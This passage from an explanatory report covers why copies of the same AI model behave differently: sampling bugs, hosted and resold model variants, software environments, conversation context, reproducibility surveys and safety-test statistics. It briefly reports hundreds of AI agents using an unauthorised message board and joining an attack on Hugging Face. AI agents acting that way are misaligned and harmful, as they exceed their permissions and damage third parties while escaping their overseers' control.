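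2. Operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token therefore sometimes disagreed, and that token could disappear from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 at temperature zero and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

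Losing the most likely token can make the remaining ones much more likely. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example at temperature 1, "look up the order" has a probability of 63.7 percent and "deny the request" has a probability of 1.9 percent. If the first option is removed and the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the probability of a denial rises to 5.2 percent.

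### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries it on a small group of users first. These checks did not catch the faults. Benchmarks are poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of 1,000 questions right, and a fault halves its accuracy on 0.8 percent of them. The expected score falls by about four questions, but random variation in the score has a standard deviation of more than nine questions.

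Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong. The company also planned to run its quality tests continuously on the live service, where they could catch routing errors.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had begun to complain in early August, but at first their complaints looked like the usual ones, and because the three faults overlapped, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

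The account comes from Anthropic, the company responsible, but it is better evidence than most outsiders could collect because Anthropic had the logs and could undo its own changes. However, the company never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution.

### One open model at many companies

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, so many companies sell access to the same one. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced a statistical test of whether such a company's answers could have come from the published weights. They sent each service the same prompts about ten times at temperature 1, ran the published weights on those prompts, and measured how often two answers had the same character in the same position. The distance between the service and the published weights is

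distance = (average match between two reference answers) + (average match between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

If two reference answers match in 10 percent of positions on average, two of the service's answers match in 13 percent, and a reference answer and a service answer match in 10 percent, the distance is 0.10 + 0.13 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.03. The distance would be zero if all three averages were equal. To allow for chance, the researchers compared the result with distances between samples that both came from the reference.

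"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's services failed every test, while all four from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, but the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication. The statistical distance between Perplexity's version of one Llama model and the original was about 0.03, roughly the same as between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

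Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because in trials the test typically caught 77 percent of the changes that the researchers had deliberately made to models.

*DiFR* (2025) tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sent them 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scored the answers token by token against a 16-bit copy on their own machines. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were farther from this reference than those from the other two companies. According to the paper, a greater distance means that a company is running the model differently, not necessarily worse.

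*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six companies' versions of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. The researchers repeatedly asked for a single token after each of 12 fixed texts, counted the answers, and computed the KL divergence from the official probabilities. DeepSeek's own service, tested against itself, scored practically zero (−0.0007) after a correction for chance. The other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57, all statistically significant differences. For comparison, the divergence was 0.23 in the earlier example where two models gave "mat" probabilities of 90 and 60 percent.

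On longer texts, the six companies' copies looked more like the original. Wu and colleagues had each service write 20 texts of 500 tokens and measured how surprising the tokens were, on average, under the official model. For four of the six companies, the worst text deviated no more than the official service's own worst text. The companies' divergence scores also had little relation to accuracy on a set of hard science questions. A host can evidently shift the probabilities of single tokens without changing the share of questions the model gets right.

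Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counts how often Kimi K2 Thinking calls a tool and checks whether each call has the right format. In November 2025, the model made 1,958 calls on Moonshot's own service and 13 percent fewer, 1,703, on Fireworks', although the format was correct every time. According to Wu and colleagues, the test consists of 4,000 requests. With that many, random sampling would give the difference between two identical services a standard deviation of at most about 45 calls, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 255.

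### Resellers, speed and error messages

Unofficial resellers sell access to other companies' models, including ones whose weights are secret. *KBF* (2026) reports that 12 of 42 services tested on eleven such platforms were inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of those claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed wherever resellers offered them. This pattern is consistent with some resellers passing off cheaper models as expensive ones, but most services had only one round of testing.

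*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official models' answers to mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the answers collected.

Services can also differ in more than the wording of their answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied open-weight models at up to 29 companies in the last quarter of 2025. Prices were mostly close to the official ones, but speed and the maximum length of text accepted varied widely, so one company's copy might be able to summarise a long contract that another's couldn't take in full. Some services reported success when a request had failed and returned an empty answer.

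For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among companies instead of always using the official service raised the average speed by about 90 percent. Several of the researchers work for a firm that sells this kind of routing, a conflict of interest they disclose. The researchers didn't check whether the faster answers were equally good.

### What outsiders can't tell

A test that finds a difference rarely reveals its cause. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities. An honest company may use different serving software or have quantised the weights without saying so. It may have a few badly configured machines among many good ones, or it may be selling a different model. A dishonest company could recognise a test and send only the test requests to the genuine model. Batch effects and faulty processors can also change answers without anyone intending it.

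DeepInfra's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed all three of Gao and colleagues' tests in 2024, but a year later it was among the services further from the reference in *DiFR*. Published test results can't show whether the company changed its weights or software in the meantime, or whether the later method detects smaller differences.

Anthropic states that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers can't check this. Busy servers would be slower and process larger batches, so an outsider who saw answers change at peak times couldn't tell whether the cause was a deliberate policy or a side effect of the load.

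The developer of an open-weight model can narrow down the cause by testing one part of the system at a time. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes Moonshot AI's later set of checks, which includes image questions that test how a company prepares pictures for the model. The set also includes mathematics problems with long answers, which expose quantisation damage and memory bugs that short tests miss.

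### Thirty systems in eight environments

Someone who controls the whole system can change one thing at a time. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) did this with 30 open-source machine-learning projects in *The Impact of Environment Configurations on the Stability of AI-Enabled Systems*. The standard environment was Ubuntu 16.04, a version of the Linux operating system, with version 3.7 of the Python language and an AMD64 processor, the type found in most PCs. Seven other environments each differed from it in one respect. The researchers ran every project 50 times in each environment and counted the projects whose results or running times changed by more than chance would explain.

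| Change from the standard environment | Projects with different results | Projects with different running times |
|---|---|---|
| macOS instead of Linux | 7 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Windows instead of Linux | 6 | 30 |
| Ubuntu 18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 | 3 | 23 |
| Python 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Python 3.8 | 5 | 24 |
| ARM64 processor, the type found in most phones | 6 | 28 |

"Results" here means a score such as classification accuracy. On average, scores fell by 4.2 percent on Windows and 0.6 percent on the ARM processor, and rose by 1.4 percent on macOS. Switching to another operating system or type of processor changed the speed of nearly every project, but the score of only about one in five.

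The 30 projects were probably more robust than most. The researchers started with a larger collection but had to exclude most of it because those projects failed to run in at least one of the eight environments. They suspect that changing the Python version matters mainly because it brings in different library versions. Because the projects ran whole machine-learning tasks, which can include training, the differences in accuracy don't show how much results from a finished set of weights would vary.

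### Same weights, different conversations

Two copies of a model can also behave differently because of what was said earlier in each conversation. A language model's input is the whole conversation so far, including its own answers. Suppose two people ask copies of one model to suggest a weekend trip, and random sampling leads one copy to suggest Lisbon and the other Oslo. If both people then ask what to pack, they will get different advice, even at temperature zero, because the two inputs contain different destinations.

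Memory extends this effect from one conversation to the next. If a product saves a note that a customer is vegetarian, it may add the note to the input months later, when the customer asks for a restaurant. Agents accumulate even more context because they read files, search results and sometimes messages from other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same model, so the split probably had more to do with when each agent was active and what it had read than with its weights.

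Differences caused by context disappear when the context is cleared, unlike differences that arise in training. If both customers start a new conversation with memory switched off, the two copies again have the same weights and the same input. Restoring the original software on two month-old laptops would not remove every difference, because one battery would still be more worn than the other.

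## Surveys and replications of published AI results

A published result in AI often comes from a single trained model, but readers usually want to know what will happen when they train their own. Other researchers can check a result in several ways, but they don't agree on names for these checks.

### Three words for checking a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results someone has checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines a result as repeatable if the original researchers can get it again, reproducible if another team can get it from the original code and data, and replicable if another team can get it with materials that team developed independently.

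Until 2020, ACM used the last two words the other way round. It swapped them to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so a "replicated" badge on a 2019 paper may mean only that someone else ran the original programs. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) and found that researchers used the three words interchangeably. The papers covered eight topics, including how to choose between two models and whether people label data consistently.

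Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises a model's score on French translation from 71 to 73. One team runs the original code and gets the same scores. A second team writes its own program and gets 70.2 and 72.1, so the scores differ but the method still helps. A third team tries the method on Finnish and finds no gain. The paper's result was right, but its conclusion doesn't extend to Finnish. Raff and colleagues count the second and third teams' checks as replications, because their definition allows new code, new data or both.

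None of these checks requires two trained models to be bitwise identical, the standard Hatta proposes for rebuilding AI systems. ACM asks only for agreement within a stated precision.

### How often other researchers get the same result

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5 percent. He usually counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three-quarters of its claims. For very large speed-ups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up could confirm a claim of 700-fold.

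Readability best predicted whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a complete program. The year of publication made no difference, which he took to mean either that there was no reproducibility crisis or that one had lasted for decades. Whether the original researchers had released their code made no difference either, but Raff had deliberately not used it.

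Code mattered much more in a study that did use it. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) picked 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They couldn't get the data or hardware needed for eight of them, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

| What the original researchers had shared | Papers attempted | Fully or partly reproduced |
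|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 |
| Data only | 15 | 5 |

The difference is large but comes from a small sample, and a paper counted as partly reproduced if even one of its experiments gave a matching result. The team also ran out of time on 12 papers, so the 40-hour limit may explain some of the failures.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Another 27 percent of the 2024 papers used open data without sharing code. Applying the success rates of Gundersen and colleagues to both groups gives

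0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

as the share of 2024 papers that other researchers could reproduce, up from 28 percent in 2014. Nobody reran the papers, and the 86 percent comes from only seven attempts. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 97 percent.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), however, found in *Position* that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, three of which were also in the larger survey. They also warn that a program may not do what the paper describes, and that researchers sometimes train a model several times and publish only the best one. Anyone who then runs the same code once will probably get a lower score.

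### How many training runs a comparison needs

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat a run, and *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) does not repeat its runs either. It partly compensates by checking whether the same trends appear across different model sizes and training set-ups.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights, small enough to train repeatedly. Three models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. The project's last fourteen versions, from all its recipes, varied only slightly more, from 75 to 82. A developer who trained each recipe once could therefore have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of the recipe. The most helpful of the three models also did worst on another test, failing 59 times, compared with 46 and 30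 for the others.

Suppose that recipe B is truly 0.3 points better than recipe A on average, and that runs of each recipe vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher trains n models with each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.5 × √(2/n)

This measures how far the observed difference typically falls from the true 0.3 points.

| Runs of each recipe | Standard error of the difference | Chance that A looks better than B |
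|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 points | 34% |
| 3 | 0.41 points | 23% |
| 10 | 0.22 points | 9% |
| 23 | 0.15 points | 2% |

Researchers commonly believe a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. The 0.3-point gap reaches that size when n = 2/0.3² = 22.2, so the researcher needs 23 runs of each recipe, or 46 in all. Even then, the measured gap will fall below 0.3 and miss the threshold about half the time. Reaching the threshold four times out of five takes about 45 runs of each recipe.

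In general, if d is the true gap and s the standard deviation between runs, the gap equals two standard errors at

n = 8 × (s/d)²

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. If the gap were 3 points instead of 0.3, one run of each recipe would be enough, as long as the researcher already knew from other experiments how much runs vary. If most of the variation comes from using a small test, as it did for Jordan's image classifiers, adding test questions is cheaper than adding training runs.

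Bethard (2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*) examined 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and judged that 48 used seeds in a risky way. Half of the 48 used one fixed seed, often to make results repeatable, which a fixed seed doesn't guarantee. The other half compared models by varying only the seed, much as in the calculation above. Bethard objects that other settings, such as the size of the training steps, also matter, so varying the seed alone shows only a small part of what an architecture can do.

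That objection is right for claims that one architecture is better than another, but varying the seed is the right test for a claim about a recipe with all its settings fixed. Bethard also recommends choosing the best seed, as one would any other setting. Jordan's experiments suggest that this helps when training is unstable but gains almost nothing when it is stable.

### Retesting models that reason about mathematics

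Testing a finished model only once can also mislead. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested published models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. The seeds in this study controlled how each model sampled its answers, and the weights stayed the same.

AIME 2024, a popular test taken from an American competition, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Over 20 repeats, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The researchers also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 percent, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that could still be chance, because an average of ten runs on 30 questions is still noisy. The testing software also affected some models' scores. One model scored 22.2 with one program and 17.7 with another,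 while a second scored 26.6 with both.

The researchers then retested many models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on each AIME test. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
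| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| s1.1 | Fine-tuning | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests. Most other models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B with reinforcement learning did little better, with DeepScaleR the clear exception. Reinforcement learning did help when it started from a plain pretrained model. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models gave the most dependable gains, and these mostly carried over to the newer 2025 questions.

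Each of these models came from one training run. Ten tests of OpenThinker can show that it is better than its starting model, but not that a second run of its recipe would produce an equally good model. The evidence that fine-tuning in general improves models is stronger, because several groups trained their own models on different data and nearly all of those models improved.

### What a safety test of one model covers

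A safety test of one set of weights applies to every copy run under the conditions tested. Regulators who approve a type of car similarly rely on a fixed design and a controlled factory. For a language model, those conditions include random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model by one reply per request misclassifies 7.6 percent of requests, and recommends at least ten replies to each.

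A retrained model is a new draw from all the models that the recipe could produce. To predict how it will behave, a developer needs to know how much those models vary. Suppose five training runs give models that comply with 2.0 percent of unsafe requests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, a sixth model should fall within

2.0 ± 2.78 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/5)

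or between about 0.5 and 3.5 percent, 95 percent of the time. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 2 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. One run gives no estimate at all.

Faults that a model either has or lacks are harder to rule out. If ten retrained models all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be 26 percent, because at that rate ten passes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more with the same confidence takes 59 passes in a row. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model 59 times, so the realistic option is to test each retrained model separately.

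A developer also can't assume that the spread in scores measured for one training recipe applies to another. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports on models that detect harmful text, each trained on one of four random samples of the same data. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.016 with 500 training examples and 0.003 to 0.005 with 1,000 or more.

How similar the models are also depends on which stage of training the developer repeats. Chang and colleagues reported that refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, but at 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Earlier safety test results should therefore be a better guide to a model if the developer repeated only the final stages of training than if the developer pretrained it again from the beginning.

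### Conclusions that survive retraining

A conclusion can hold across training runs even if individual answers don't. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two models that differed only in their seed complied with 73 percent and 82 percent of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more likely to comply in every combination.

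The effect of temperature in the same study was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned versions of one model complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite. For the other model, temperature made no clear difference.

Gundersen and colleagues also distinguish between getting the same numbers and reaching the same conclusion. One paper they reproduced contained 46 experiments. About 17 gave identical results, another 17 gave different numbers that supported the original conclusion, and 12 failed. Four of the papers they attempted didn't specify their random seeds or random-number generators, and the team reproduced all four at least in part. The team would probably have had more trouble if these papers' conclusions had depended on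 a lucky seed.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also checked two general claims about reasoning models. The first, that longer answers are more often wrong, held across seeds and for both kinds of further training. They found no consistent sign of the second, that such training makes a model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer problems when given several attempts.

An average result may not be enough for someone who depends on one particular model. Fraser and colleagues' results give a developer good reason to expect that fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals, but the developer still has to test the new model to find out which unsafe requests it will answer.
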